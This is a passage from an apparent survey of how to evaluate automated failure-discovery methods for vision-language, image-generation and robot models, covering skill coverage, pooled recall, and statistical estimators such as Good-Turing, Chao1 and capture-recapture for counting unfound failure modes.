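### Whether probing a skill reveals a failure

To count skills, Jain and colleagues sorted the questions into a shared taxonomy:

1. A vision-language model listed the basic skills that each valid question required.
2. They pooled the lists from all six methods and removed near-duplicates.
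3. A clustering program grouped the remaining skills, and a language model named each group.
4. They merged groups with nearly identical names and assigned each method's questions to the final skills.

They also sorted the skills into broader "meta-skills". Pooling the lists before clustering is a good choice, because separate taxonomies might give one skill two names or split it more finely for one method than for another. But the taxonomy then depends on which methods are compared, so skill counts from different papers aren't comparable.

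A skill counts as probed if more than 20 of a method's valid questions require it, whether or not the target answers them correctly. A target that answered all the same questions correctly would therefore still have 126 probed skills. The untrained questioner and RL+SFT each probed 109. The difference between 126 and 109 is 16% more skills probed, though Jain and colleagues describe it as 16% more failures.

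The failure rates for individual skills are more informative. Across skills with more than 100 questions, the average failure rate was 48.3% for RL and 33.4% for the untrained questioner, which is good evidence that RL's higher failure discovery rate isn't due to just a few skills.

A skill's failure rate doesn't establish a failure mode unless it is well above the overall rate. Jain and colleagues list 11 skills that only the reinforcement learning methods probed, with an average failure rate of about 50%. The highest rate, 61.2% for hierarchical reasoning, was only 13.6 points above the overall rate for those methods, so none of the 11 would pass a threshold of 20 points above it. Six would pass if compared with the untrained questioner's overall rate of 32.2%, but the trained questioners wrote harder questions in general, so the gap may have little to do with the particular skills.

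A question also typically requires about three skills, and a wrong answer counts against all of them. One RL question asks which traffic light is immediately to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. A model that can't find the stop sign will get the question wrong, which raises its apparent failure rate for spatial reasoning even if its spatial reasoning is fine.

The failure rate for a skill also depends on which model writes the questions. The largest target failed 23.5% of questions about user interfaces when Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote them, and 50.0% when the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B did. An evaluator would need a fixed set of questions to measure how bad the target is at reading interfaces.

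The number of skills also grows with the number of questions. RL probed 78 skills when it wrote one question per photograph, 126 with two and 137 with four. Some of this growth probably occurs just because more questions make it easier for a skill to pass the cut-off of 20. Going from one question to two added 48 skills, almost three times RL's lead over the untrained questioner.

### Agreement with people

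Jain and colleagues asked five crowd workers to judge each example in a sample. Gemini's judgments matched theirs on whether a question was valid in 80% of 2,000 cases, and on whether the target model's answer was wrong in 75% of 1,200 cases. Jain and colleagues consider this strong agreement, but it is less impressive when compared with the agreement expected by chance.

If Gemini and the workers each called 84% of questions valid, independently of each other, they would agree 73% of the time. Agreement of 80% is only modestly better, unless the sample had an unusually large share of invalid questions. For wrong answers, chance agreement would be around 50%, so agreement of 75% is about halfway between chance and perfect.

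The effect of Gemini's mistakes on the ranking depends on their type. RL's failure discovery rate is 7.7 points higher than ConMe's. If Gemini mislabelled a random 25% of answers from both methods, this gap would be half the true one, which would be about 15 points. But if Gemini were more likely to reject correct answers to complicated questions, RL would gain an unfair advantage because its questions require more skills. Jain and colleagues say the human study confirms that RL's gains are genuine. Separate agreement rates for each method would be the most direct evidence of this.

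### When coverage scores stop separating methods

A different problem with coverage scores is that every method may score close to the maximum. In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In a simulation, a robot had to pick up one of seven objects, such as an apple or a sponge, from different positions. The researchers ran 200 tests with each method and repeated each experiment ten times.

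The baselines were random testing and FSCS-ART, which picks scenes that differ from those already tested. The other four methods add a decision tree (DT) or random forest (RF) classifier that predicts which scenes the model will fail on. The table shows results for GR00T-N1.6, one of the tested models.

| Method | Failure rate | Positions tested | Positions with a failure | Objects with a failure |
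|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35.6% | about 86% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| FSCS-ART | 36.5% | about 86% | 79.9% | 95.8% |
| FSCSART_DT | 64.8% | about 86% | 81.0% | 88.6% |
| Sorting_DT | 62.8% | 78.1% | 81.6% | 92.9% |
| Sorting_RF | 65.3% | about 86% | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| Weighted_RF | 62.8% | about 86% | 82.5% | 97.1% |

Five of the six methods tested about 86% of the positions, although their failure rates differed by up to 30 points. Object coverage also leaves almost no room for a better method to show an improvement, because random testing already found failures on an average of 6.7 of the 7 objects.

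Random testing does so well because object coverage requires only one failure per object. With 200 tests and seven objects, each object gets about 29 tests. Even if the robot dropped apples only 3% of the time, random testing would have about a 59% chance of producing at least one drop. The apple would then count as a failed object, although the robot handles apples very well.

Object coverage was still useful for interpreting the failure rates. Sorting_RF had the highest failure rate and the lowest object coverage, which suggests that it concentrated on the objects where the model was most likely to fail. Weighted_RF's failure rate was 2.5 points lower, but it found failures on almost every object.

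A harder measure would distinguish the methods better. An evaluator could count only objects on which the robot fails clearly more often than it does overall, or count combinations of object and position. It would also help to record how many tests each method needs to reach full coverage, because two methods that both reach it may do so at very different speeds.

### Search spaces and exhaustive checks

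An evaluator who can test every input in some limited space can compute true recall within it. Whether this is practical depends on the size of the space. Three recent evaluations handle this very differently.

| | Revelio | FailureAtlas | FuzzingRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested models | Vision-language models | Image generators | Vision-language models |
| Search space | About a billion sets of driving concepts, plus an indoor version | About 7.36 million prompts | Questions about COCO photographs, covering 24 abilities in 8 styles |
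| Budget | 1,000 queries | 439,467 prompts with 25 images each, for one model | One question per photograph and ability, after four rounds of training |
| Comparison | Random search | Full search of the unpruned prompts | Untrained questioners |
| Exhaustive part | None | All prompts left after pruning | None |

*Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called Revelio. For driving, Revelio combines concepts from a list of 30, such as a cyclist, fog or a distant barrier, and a simulator draws matching scenes. The tested model chooses whether to stop, slow down or continue. An indoor version uses 33 concepts to test whether models notice household hazards. Each search tries 200 sets of concepts with five images each, and reports a set as a failure mode if the model fails on at least three images.

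Revelio can use either beam search or GPTS. Beam search starts with single concepts and extends the most promising sets. GPTS starts with beam search, then uses a statistical model of the results to choose further sets. The table shows the share of tested sets that each search reported as failure modes. The brackets give the number of its ten worst sets on which the model failed in at least 80% of 20 new tests. Random search often reported fewer than ten failure modes, so its ten worst sets include some below the 60% threshold.

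| Tested model and setting | Random search | Beam search | GPTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (medium thinking), driving | 1.5% (2) | 6.5% (6) | 10.5% (10) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, driving | 38.0% (5) | 48.0% (10) | 60.5% (10) |
| Gemini 3 Flash (medium thinking), indoor | 0.5% (1) | 13.2% (4) | 4.5% (5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, indoor | 0.0% (0) | 8.4% (0) | 5.5% (8) |

Which search reports more failure modes depends on whether the scenes are driving or indoor. On indoor scenes, beam search reported more failure modes for Sonnet than GPTS did, but Sonnet failed only 2% of the new tests on beam search's ten worst sets, compared with 75% on GPTS's. Chance variation across five images can't explain the 2%, because a set with a true failure rate of 2% would meet the three-out-of-five criterion only about once in 10,000 tries. Something about the images, questions or scoring probably differed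 between the search and the new tests.

Many of the reported failure modes also overlap. For Gemini with medium thinking, the top five driving failures from GPTS all involve distant debris in the same simulator town. The first combines only those two concepts and the other four each add one more, such as a green light, so the five are probably one failure.

Chaudhary and colleagues measure diversity as the average Jaccard distance between failure modes. For each pair, this is the fraction of their combined concepts that appear in only one of the two. The five debris failures would score 0.43, although they may all be the same problem. A method can also score higher by finding very few failures. With Gemini on low thinking, random search found only two driving failures, which shared no concepts, so it scored the maximum of 1.00. GPTS found 32 and scored 0.76.

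Chaudhary and colleagues didn't search any part of the space exhaustively, but they could have tested every set of one or two concepts in roughly seven to nine hours at the speed they report. Thirty concepts form at most 465 such sets, which would take up to 2,325 queries with five images each. Subject to sampling error, this would give them a complete list of the failures that involve one or two of these concepts, and they could then measure each search's recall on it.

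Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did something close to this for image generators in *FailureAtlas*. They combined 758 subjects, such as "dog", with up to two of 437 attributes, such as "jumping", to form prompts. A prompt counted as a failure if its 25 generated images passed less than 80% of the judge's checks against the prompt. When a prompt failed, they skipped all longer prompts that contained it, assuming that adding attributes rarely makes an image easier to draw.

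For Stable Diffusion 1.5, this pruning left 303,893 prompts with two attributes, and the search appears to have covered them all. It found 133,850 failures, so recall can be calculated at earlier points in the search. A predictor chose which prompts to test first. After about 12,500 prompts, or 4.1% of the total, the search had found 10,000 failures, a recall of 7.5%. After about 65,000 prompts, or 21%, it had found 50,000, a recall of 37%. Testing in random order would have given recalls of about 4.1% and 21%, so the predictor nearly doubled the number of failures found by each point.

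These recall figures apply only to failures that the vocabulary can express and the pruning doesn't skip. They also depend on the judge, a vision-language model that agreed with people on 96% of subjects but only about 85% of attributes. If most of the disagreements on attributes are good images that the judge rejected, even perfectly drawn attributes would score around 85%, close to the threshold for failure.

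The total number of failures is even harder to interpret. The search found 247,430 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 439,942 in SDXL Turbo, although SDXL Turbo is the more capable model. The weaker model failed on more short prompts, so the search skipped more of the longer ones. For this reason, Chen and colleagues warn against comparing the totals. Because the threshold is fixed, the totals also include very common failures. Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed on 84% of the tested prompts with one attribute, so few of them can be much harder for it than a typical one-attribute prompt.

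Fixed test sets are easier to check exhaustively, because an evaluator can run the model on everything. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) ranks images by the risk that a model will fail when they are distorted, then measures the share of all failures that fall in the top 20%. On one set of mild distortions, the top 20% contained 67% of the failures, compared with 58% when images were ranked by the model's confidence. This is true recall, but it counts failing images, and a thousand of them might belong to a single failure mode.

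*FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) has the most open-ended search space, because its questioner can write any question. It measures the fooling rate (the share of questions that the tested model gets wrong), the share of questions that are unanswerable, and the share that are distinct. The trained questioner had a fooling rate of 34.5%. It started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose rate was 0% because every question it wrote was unanswerable, which makes it a weak baseline for judging how well the trained questioner finds failures. GPT-4o and the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B are more useful baselines, at 7.6% and 6.7%.

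The main comparison probably tested Qwen2.5-VL-32B, not GPT-4o as Xu and colleagues say. Both 34.5% and 6.7% match results they give elsewhere for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Another of their tables gives GPT-4o an accuracy of 83.9% on the trained questioner's questions, which is a failure rate of only 16.1%. If so, the trained questioner had practised on the tested model and the others hadn't.

The share of distinct questions also differed little between the methods, ranging from 91% to 96%, with the trained questioner near the bottom. Each questioner had to ask about 24 different abilities for every photograph, which almost guarantees different questions. The score compares questions only within a photograph, so a questioner could ask the same 24 questions about every photograph and get 100%.

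### Pooled recall

When exhaustive search isn't possible, evaluators can combine the failures that several methods found and use the result as a partial list. They confirm each report on fresh examples, merge duplicates, and calculate:

pooled recall = distinct confirmed failure modes found by the method ÷ distinct confirmed failure modes found by any method

Suppose methods A and B find 40 confirmed failure modes between them. A found 24, B found 26, and 10 of these are the same. A's pooled recall is 60% and B's is 65%. A third method, C, then finds 30, of which 20 are new. The pool grows to 60, and the scores change even though A and B still have the same results:

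| Method | Failure modes found | Pooled recall before C | Pooled recall after C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 60% | 40% |
| B | 26 | 65% | 43% |
| C | 30 | – | 50% |

Pooled recall can never be lower than coverage, because the pool leaves out every failure that all the methods missed. If the model has 120 failure modes in total, A's coverage is 20%. Adding more methods usually brings pooled recall closer to coverage, but methods that miss the same failures add little. If all the methods use the same language model to generate candidate failures, they could have high pooled recall and still miss every failure that it wouldn't generate.

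The ranking by pooled recall is more reliable than the percentages. All the methods share the same denominator, so adding another method can't change the order of the existing ones. Pooled recall therefore ranks methods in the same order as a count of their distinct confirmed failures. Its main advantage over the count is that evaluators have to build the pool, which shows what each method found that the others missed. They can also use the overlap between methods to estimate how many failures none of them found.

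The rule for merging duplicates can matter much more. Suppose 10 of A's 24 failure modes are variations on one problem that B didn't find, like the five debris failures from Revelio. Merging them into one leaves A with 15 failure modes and the original pool with 31. A's pooled recall falls from 60% to 48% and B's rises from 65% to 84%, so B's lead grows from 5 points to more than 35.

Jain and colleagues' taxonomy allows a similar calculation for skills. RL probed 126 skills, of which 117 were also probed by at least one baseline. The baselines probed six more that neither reinforcement learning method did. The four baselines together therefore probed at least 123 skills, almost as many as RL, but they needed four sets of questions. The pool contains at least 134 skills, so pooled recall is at most 94% for RL and 81% for the untrained questioner. These are shares of skills probed, and a pool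 of confirmed failures could look quite different.

A skill can also count as "missed" just because a method rarely asked about it. Interface recognition is on the list of skills that both reinforcement learning methods missed, but Jain and colleagues report elsewhere that the target failed 56.6% of RL's questions on it. RL may have asked 20 or fewer such questions, which would put the skill below the cut-off.

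*ProbeLLM* (2026) uses a related approach to compare its discovery method for language models with existing benchmarks. It clusters equal numbers of failures from both sources together, then counts how many clusters contain failures from only one source and how many contain failures from both. Equal numbers matter because a source that supplied ten times as many failures would appear in more clusters even if its failures were no more varied.

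### Conditions for a fair comparison

Every method should get the same number of queries to the tested model, including queries made during training, because RL and expert iteration learned from the target's answers and the untrained questioner did not. If a developer will test only one model, all the training queries count towards testing it. If they can reuse the questioner on many models, the training queries are shared among them, so an evaluator should report results with and without training queries. However, Xu and colleagues found that further training kept raising their questioner's success against its target, but its success against other models levelled off or fell after about four rounds.

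The methods also have to use the same number of images per report. When Chaudhary and colleagues used ten images per set instead of five, with the same total budget, the share of driving sets that GPTS reported as failures fell from 10.5% to 4.5%. More images per set make false reports less likely but leave fewer sets to test. The same method would therefore look better on raw counts with five images per set than with ten.

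The same judge, with the same instructions, should assess all the methods, and it should not be a model that supplied rewards during training. Otherwise a questioner can score well by learning to exploit that model's mistakes. Jain and colleagues, for example, used Gemini only for the final evaluation. The methods should also share a question generator where possible, as they do in *ProEval*, which warns that the generator's own mistakes could affect the failure rates.

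The evaluator should deduplicate all the reports together under one rule, without knowing which method each came from. For sets of concepts, a simple rule is to drop a longer set unless its extra concept makes the model perform clearly worse. This rule would probably reduce the debris failures to one. For written descriptions, people or a language model can decide which ones refer to the same problem, and the evaluator should publish the merged list so others can check it.

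A random search with the same budget shows how hard the problem is. GPTS reported 60.5% of its driving sets as failures for Claude Haiku and 16.0% for Gemini with low thinking. Random search reported 38.0% for Haiku and 1.0% for Gemini, so guidance multiplied the rate by about 1.6 for Haiku and by 16 for Gemini. A second baseline that looks only for variety helps show how much of a method's improvement comes from predicting failures. In Kanwal and colleagues' experiments, this baseline did barely better than random testing, so most of their improvement must have come from prediction.

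Each method also needs several independent runs, particularly when failures are rare. If a search finds two failure modes on average and they turn up independently, it will find none in about 14% of runs and at least four in another 14%. Several of Revelio's indoor results are this small. For Gemini with low thinking, random search found two failure modes and GPTS found one, which is very weak evidence about which method is better. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) used four runs for its driving test and two for a four-legged robot. ProEval and FATE-VLA both used ten, enough to estimate roughly how much results vary.

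## Estimating how many failures remain unfound

Pooled recall leaves out every failure mode that all the methods missed. Evaluators can't list those modes, but they can estimate how many there are from how often the known ones turn up in a random sample of the model's failures. If many modes turn up only once, there are probably more to find, but if the same few keep turning up, there are probably few others.

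Ecologists use this reasoning to count species. They can't catch every insect in a rainforest, so they catch some, identify them, and estimate how many species they missed. Böhme (2018) explains in *STADS* that common species carry almost no information about the missed ones, because they would be in the sample anyway. The useful information comes from the species that turned up once or twice. Ecologists have also estimated that there are 8.7 million species on Earth, of which people have discovered about 14%.

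The same calculation applies to a model if we treat each failure (one wrong answer) as an insect and each failure mode as a species.

### The chance that the next failure is new

Suppose an evaluator draws 200 failures at random from all the inputs that a vision-language model gets wrong and sorts them into 30 failure modes. Twelve modes appear once and six appear twice. The other twelve account for the remaining 176 failures.

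The missing mass is the probability that the next randomly drawn failure belongs to a failure mode not yet seen. The usual estimate comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who developed it while breaking codes in the Second World War:

missing mass ≈ modes seen once ÷ failures drawn = 12/200 = 6%

This works because a failure would have been new if drawn last only if its mode appears once in the sample. That is true of 12 of the 200 failures, so the next failure should show a new mode about 6% of the time. The evaluator can therefore expect to draw about 17 more failures before finding a new mode.

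The estimate is fairly rough with 200 failures. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, gives a formula for its average squared error. With f₁ modes seen once, f₂ seen twice and n failures, it is approximately:

mean squared error ≈ [2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)] ÷ n

For the example, this gives a typical error of 2.4 percentage points, so the true missing mass could plausibly be from about 1% to 11%. With 200 failures, the typical error is about 5.5 points even for the least favourable mix of common and rare modes.

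Guaranteeing the estimate's accuracy takes many more failures. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a bound on the estimate's error that holds with 95% probability, regardless of how failures are distributed across modes. With 200 failures, the bound is 36 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 10,300 failures.

Using a better formula than Good–Turing helps only a little. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, show that Good–Turing is the first term of a longer series, which also uses the numbers of modes seen twice, three times and so on. In the example, adding the second term would lower the estimate by 0.03 points. They then searched automatically for better formulas and found some with about 80% of Good–Turing's mean squared error, which would reduce the typical error in the example from 2.4 points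 to about 2.2.

### The number of unseen failure modes

A missing mass of 6% could consist of nine modes that each cause about 0.7% of failures, or of 600 modes that each cause 0.01%. To estimate the number, ecologists often use a formula called Chao1, after the statistician Anne Chao:

unseen modes ≈ f₁² ÷ (2f₂) = 12² ÷ (2 × 6) = 12

For simplicity, suppose all the rare modes are equally common, and each appears λ times on average in a sample of this size. The numbers of rare modes seen zero times, once and twice are then roughly in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Here the number seen twice is half the number seen once, so λ is 1, and the number of unseen modes should equal the number seen once.

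The formula can overshoot in small samples, so many researchers use a bias-corrected version:

unseen modes ≈ f₁(f₁ − 1) ÷ [2(f₂ + 1)] = (12 × 11) ÷ (2 × 7) = 9.4

This puts the total at about 39 modes. The evaluator has found 30 of them, so coverage is about 76%, but those 30 cause an estimated 94% of the failures.

The true total may be much higher, because Chao1 estimates a minimum. If some modes are far rarer than others, they add to the number of unseen modes but hardly ever to the counts Chao1 uses, which are of modes seen once or twice. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) reports that Chao considers a single best estimate of the total unreasonable, because any amount of missing mass could be divided among arbitrarily many species.

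Evaluators can check the estimates by using them to predict how many new modes a larger sample will contain. Böhme's paper gives a related formula for this. In the example, it predicts about seven new modes in the next 200 failures. If 20 turn up, the original estimate was too low. Without more data, an evaluator can use the first half of the sample to predict how many new modes appear in the second. Ecologists usually advise against predicting beyond twice the current sample size.

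### What happens when modes split or merge

Like scores against a known list, these estimates depend on how finely the evaluator divides failures into modes. The effect is large here because the choice mainly affects the rare modes. The table shows the same 200 failures sorted in three ways.

| Sorting rule | Modes seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Missing mass | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
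| Original | 30 | 12 | 6 | 6% | 39 |
| Four of the modes seen twice split in two | 34 | 20 | 2 | 10% | 97 |
| Six of the modes seen once merged into three pairs | 27 | 6 | 9 | 3% | 28.5 |

Splitting four small modes more than doubles the estimated total. The missing mass changes less, but still ranges from 3% to 10%. An evaluator should therefore report the estimates under at least one finer and one coarser rule.

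Another problem is that a mode seen once may be just an isolated mistake. Suppose the evaluator tests the 12 modes seen once on fresh examples and finds no performance gap for five of them. The missing mass then falls to 3.5% and the estimated total to 28. The estimates depend on the modes with the least evidence, so it makes sense to spend most of the checking effort on those modes.

### Estimating from the overlap between two methods

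An evaluator who has run two discovery methods can estimate how many failures remain unfound from the number that both methods found, instead of counting repeats. Ecologists call this capture–recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked.

Suppose method A finds 20 confirmed failure modes, method B finds 15, and 10 are the same. B found half of A's modes. If B finds half of all modes, its 15 are half of the total:

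estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both = (20 × 15) ÷ 10 = 30

The two methods found 25 different modes, so an estimated five remain unfound.

Small changes in the overlap change the estimate considerably. If the methods had shared 12 modes, the estimate would be 25 in total and two unfound. With eight shared modes, it would be 37.5 in total and about ten unfound. If both methods picked modes at random from 30, the overlap would still differ from its expected value by two or more about a quarter of the time. A slightly stricter or looser rule for deciding that two descriptions mean the same thing could shift the overlap by as much.

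Now suppose the model has 30 more failure modes that neither method can detect. Both methods return the same reports as before, so the estimate is still 30, although the true total is 60. The evaluator would put coverage at 83% when it is 42%.

Böhme gives an example of this problem from ecology, where a net doesn't catch species smaller than its mesh. Discovery methods often share the same limits on what they can find. Many form groups from CLIP embeddings, and many rely on language models, which Hosseini and colleagues found tend to propose the same misleading cues.

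The estimate can also be far too low even when every failure has some chance of being found. Suppose a model has 20 easy failure modes, which each method finds 90% of the time, and 40 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each method finds 22 modes, about 16.6 of which the other also finds. The formula gives a total of about 29, less than half the true 60, because the overlap consists almost entirely of easy modes and so mainly reflects how many of those there are.

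Methods that specialise in different kinds of failure cause the opposite error. If one method mostly finds failures involving people and the other mostly finds those involving road signs, they will share few modes even if together they have found nearly all the modes, so the estimated total will be too high.

### Software testing as species discovery

The best evidence on how these estimates behave in a search for faults comes from software testing. A fuzzer is a program that generates huge numbers of inputs to try to crash another program. Böhme treats each input as an animal and its path through the code as its species, and assigns crashing and non-crashing inputs to different species. If nothing has crashed so far, any crash must belong to an unseen species, so the missing mass is an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash.

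In his main example, the fuzzer AFL tested libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, for a week. The estimated totals in the first two rows below follow from the published counts.

| Time | Paths found | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance that the next input takes a new path | Estimated total paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | 7 in a million | about 6,370 |
| 24 hours | about 5,090 | 95 | 42 | 0.8 in a million | about 5,200 |
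| 7 days | 5,392 | not given | not given | not given | 5,408 |

The Good–Turing estimate was much steadier than the alternative, the time since the last new path, which could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds. The estimated total number of paths was less reliable. By the end of the week, AFL had found nearly 200 more paths than the total estimated after one day. The displayed path coverage at 24 hours was 97.9%, but later discoveries show that it was at most about 94%.

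Böhme then ran AFL on six programs, ten times each for 100 hours, and reported reasonably low bias. But Liyanage and colleagues later compared seven estimators of the total and found that fuzzers went on to reach more code than the predicted maximum. They also plotted the amount of code reached against the logarithm of time for week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs, and saw no sign of it levelling off for 31 of the programs. This makes estimates of the total hard to interpret.

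### Why adaptive search breaks the estimates

Good–Turing and Chao1 assume that draws are independent and that each species' chance of being drawn stays constant. AFL violates this by design, because it keeps any input that reaches a new path and makes variations on it, which often reach other new paths nearby.

Adaptive search can make progress impossible to predict. In the libjpeg-turbo run, AFL had reached 70.5% of the program's statements after 10 minutes. The estimators predicted 71.7% at 15 minutes, but the true figure was 83.3%. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, point out that the chance of finding a given error rises over time under adaptive search, and propose new estimators that account for this.

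Discovery methods for AI models also adapt, which can make the estimates too high or too low. Revelio extends sets of concepts that already cause failures, and AdaVision searches for photographs similar to known failures. Suppose an evaluator has the 200 random failures from the first example, then runs such a method and gets five more failures for each of the 12 modes seen once. The sample now has 260 failures and no mode seen just once, so the estimated missing mass is zero and the estimated total is 30 modes, even though the method found only more examples of known modes.

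A method that avoids repeats instead makes these estimates too high. Jain and colleagues rewarded their questioner for asking questions unlike its earlier successful ones. If a method like this produced 50 failures in 50 different modes, the estimated missing mass would be 100% and Chao1 would estimate 1,275 modes. But the reward would have caused the lack of repeats, and the model might have only 60 failure modes.

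Some researchers have proposed waiting until the effect of adaptation wears off. They suggest that estimates for fuzzers become reliable once the number of program elements seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test this by comparing adaptive fuzzers with random ones and by using artificial programs whose true total is known. It was published before any results were collected, so the proposal remains a hypothesis.

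Another assumption is that each failure belongs to just one mode. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) reports that Good–Turing substantially overestimates risk in software, where one input can run many new pieces of code at once. The same would happen if an evaluator counted a wrong answer against every skill the question required. Suppose the 12 modes seen once came from only four failures, three in each. Good–Turing would still give 12/200, or 6%, but only 4 of the 200 failures contained a mode seen once, so the chance that the next failure contains a new mode is about 2%.

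A separate random sample of failures gives an estimate of how much a discovery method has found, even if the method searches adaptively. If 130 of 200 randomly sampled failures fall into modes that the method reported, those modes account for about 65% of the model's failures, give or take 7 points. The number of modes that make up the other 35% remains unknown, and the sample can require a lot of labelling. If the model is wrong on 5% of inputs, finding 200 failures would take about 4,000 labelled inputs.

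### The chance that a user meets an unfound failure

The number of unfound failure modes can be a poor guide to how likely a user is to meet one. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (July 2026) note in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* that ten faults behind an obscure settings menu affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen. Earlier methods, such as capture–recapture with several inspectors, estimate how many defects a program has, whereas Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas want to know how likely users are to run into one that testing missed.

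One method treats each report from a beta tester as a random draw and each defect as a class. It assumes that every defect reported once came from a pool of endlessly many defects, each so rare that no two reports would ever describe the same one. The most likely value for the probability that a report comes from this pool is then the Good–Turing figure, the number of defects reported once divided by the number of reports. In practice, some of the defects reported once will be ordinary ones that could be reported again. The figure is therefore, on average, at least as high as the true missing mass (the probability that the next report describes a defect not yet reported), which is why it is called an upper bound.

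They tested it on simulated programs because real bug archives usually record that someone reported a defect but not how many users encountered it. The table shows results for a program with 20 equally common defects.

| Reports | Average estimate | Average true missing mass | Samples in which the estimate was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
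| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The bound holds on average, but with 25 or 50 reports the true risk was higher than the estimate in over 40% of samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites a result that the average safety margin is at most 1/n, which is only half a percentage point for 200 failures. Someone deciding whether to release a model should therefore use the upper end of the likely range, about 11% in the first example, rather than the 6% estimate.

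The bound also requires the reports to be independent draws from the people who will use the product, with one entry for each encounter with a defect rather than one for each defect. The product must stay the same, because fixing one defect can expose others. Retraining a model to remove its known failures produces a new model, which needs a new sample.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe the result as the chance that a user meets an undiscovered defect, but every draw in their model is already an encounter with a defect. To get the chance per input, an evaluator has to multiply the result by the failure rate. If a model is wrong on 5% of inputs and 6% of its failures belong to unseen modes, about 0.3% of inputs lead to an unseen failure mode. Over 1,000 independent inputs, a user would have about a 95% chance of meeting at least one such failure.

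Discovery methods rarely draw inputs the way users do, so an evaluator can't put their counts into this formula without adjustment. Suppose unseen modes cause 2% of a model's failures on daytime photographs and 12% of its failures on nighttime ones. If 10% of the failures in the search happen at night, the missing mass for the search is 3%. If 40% of users' failures happen at night, the missing mass for users is 6%. An evaluator who knows both shares can estimate the missing mass separately for day and night, then reweight the estimates to match users' failures. Reweighting can't account for failures on kinds of input that the search never produces.

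Any sample is also limited in what it can reveal about very rare failures. A failure mode that causes 1% of all failures will be absent from a random sample of 200 about 13% of the time. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas cite a proof that nobody can consistently estimate the missing mass without making assumptions about how common the rarest classes are. This is compatible with the small errors that Skorski calculates. The error in percentage points shrinks as the sample grows, but the missing mass shrinks too, so the error can remain large relative to it. A developer may be able to show that unseen modes cause less than 5% of failures, but would find it much harder to tell whether they cause 0.1% or 0.001%.

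### Uses on language models

Researchers have begun to apply these estimators to language models, mostly for purposes other than finding failures. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses Good–Turing to show that the share of arbitrary facts that appear only once in the training data sets an approximate minimum on how often a well-calibrated model will make up facts of that kind.

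*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) is closer to failure discovery, because it estimates what a language model's search has missed. The search was for short instructions, such as "no filler words", that improve a prompt. A language model proposed instructions in several separate runs, and the paper uses the repeats to estimate how many useful ones remained unfound.

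The estimated totals were very unstable. For HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require information from more than one document, Chao1 estimated a total of 337 instructions. Leaving out one run at a time gave estimates from 159 to 498, and using a stronger language model to propose the instructions gave 1,061. The estimate therefore described what a particular model was likely to propose, not a fixed set of useful instructions.

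The rule for merging similar instructions also affected the estimates. Under a strict rule, nearly every instruction counted as unique, and the count showed no sign of levelling off. Under a looser rule, the same data gave estimates from about 191 for one benchmark to 550 for another.

Spangher and colleagues also ran a backtest. They fitted a curve to a prompt's score as they added the first instructions, then checked its predictions against the scores with more instructions. The median error was about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 for up to eight further instructions, and about 0.03 beyond that. These errors are small, but the backtest didn't check the estimated number of unfound instructions, so it doesn't support using Chao1 to count failures.

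In the backtest, the curve was less successful at predicting the maximum score. Later scores exceeded the predicted maximum 27% of the time, when the aim was 5%. The researchers then added restrictions, including that the predicted maximum be at least as high as the best score so far. The rate then fell to 2.4% for predictions up to eight instructions ahead, though it was still 8.9% on one benchmark.

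On four of five benchmarks in the study, instructions that turned up once were more useful on average than those that turned up three or more times. How often a search finds something may have little to do with how much it matters, so failures that remain unseen are not necessarily minor.

A language model's failure modes may not have a total worth estimating. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that, within one application, the number of known modes grows with the logarithm of the number of failures examined. Each doubling of the sample would then add about the same number of modes. If 200 failures revealed 30 modes and each doubling added five, 3,200 failures would reveal 50, and the count would keep growing as the sample did. The paper notes that the proposal still needs a direct test, which would count the modes in random subsets of different sizes. Any evaluator with a few hundred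 failures sorted into modes could run this test.

No published study appears to apply Good–Turing, Chao1 or capture–recapture to the failure modes of a vision-language model. Most existing lists of failures are unsuitable for these methods. For example, the GESD list for object detectors includes only failures that recurred, so Good–Turing would estimate its missing mass as zero.
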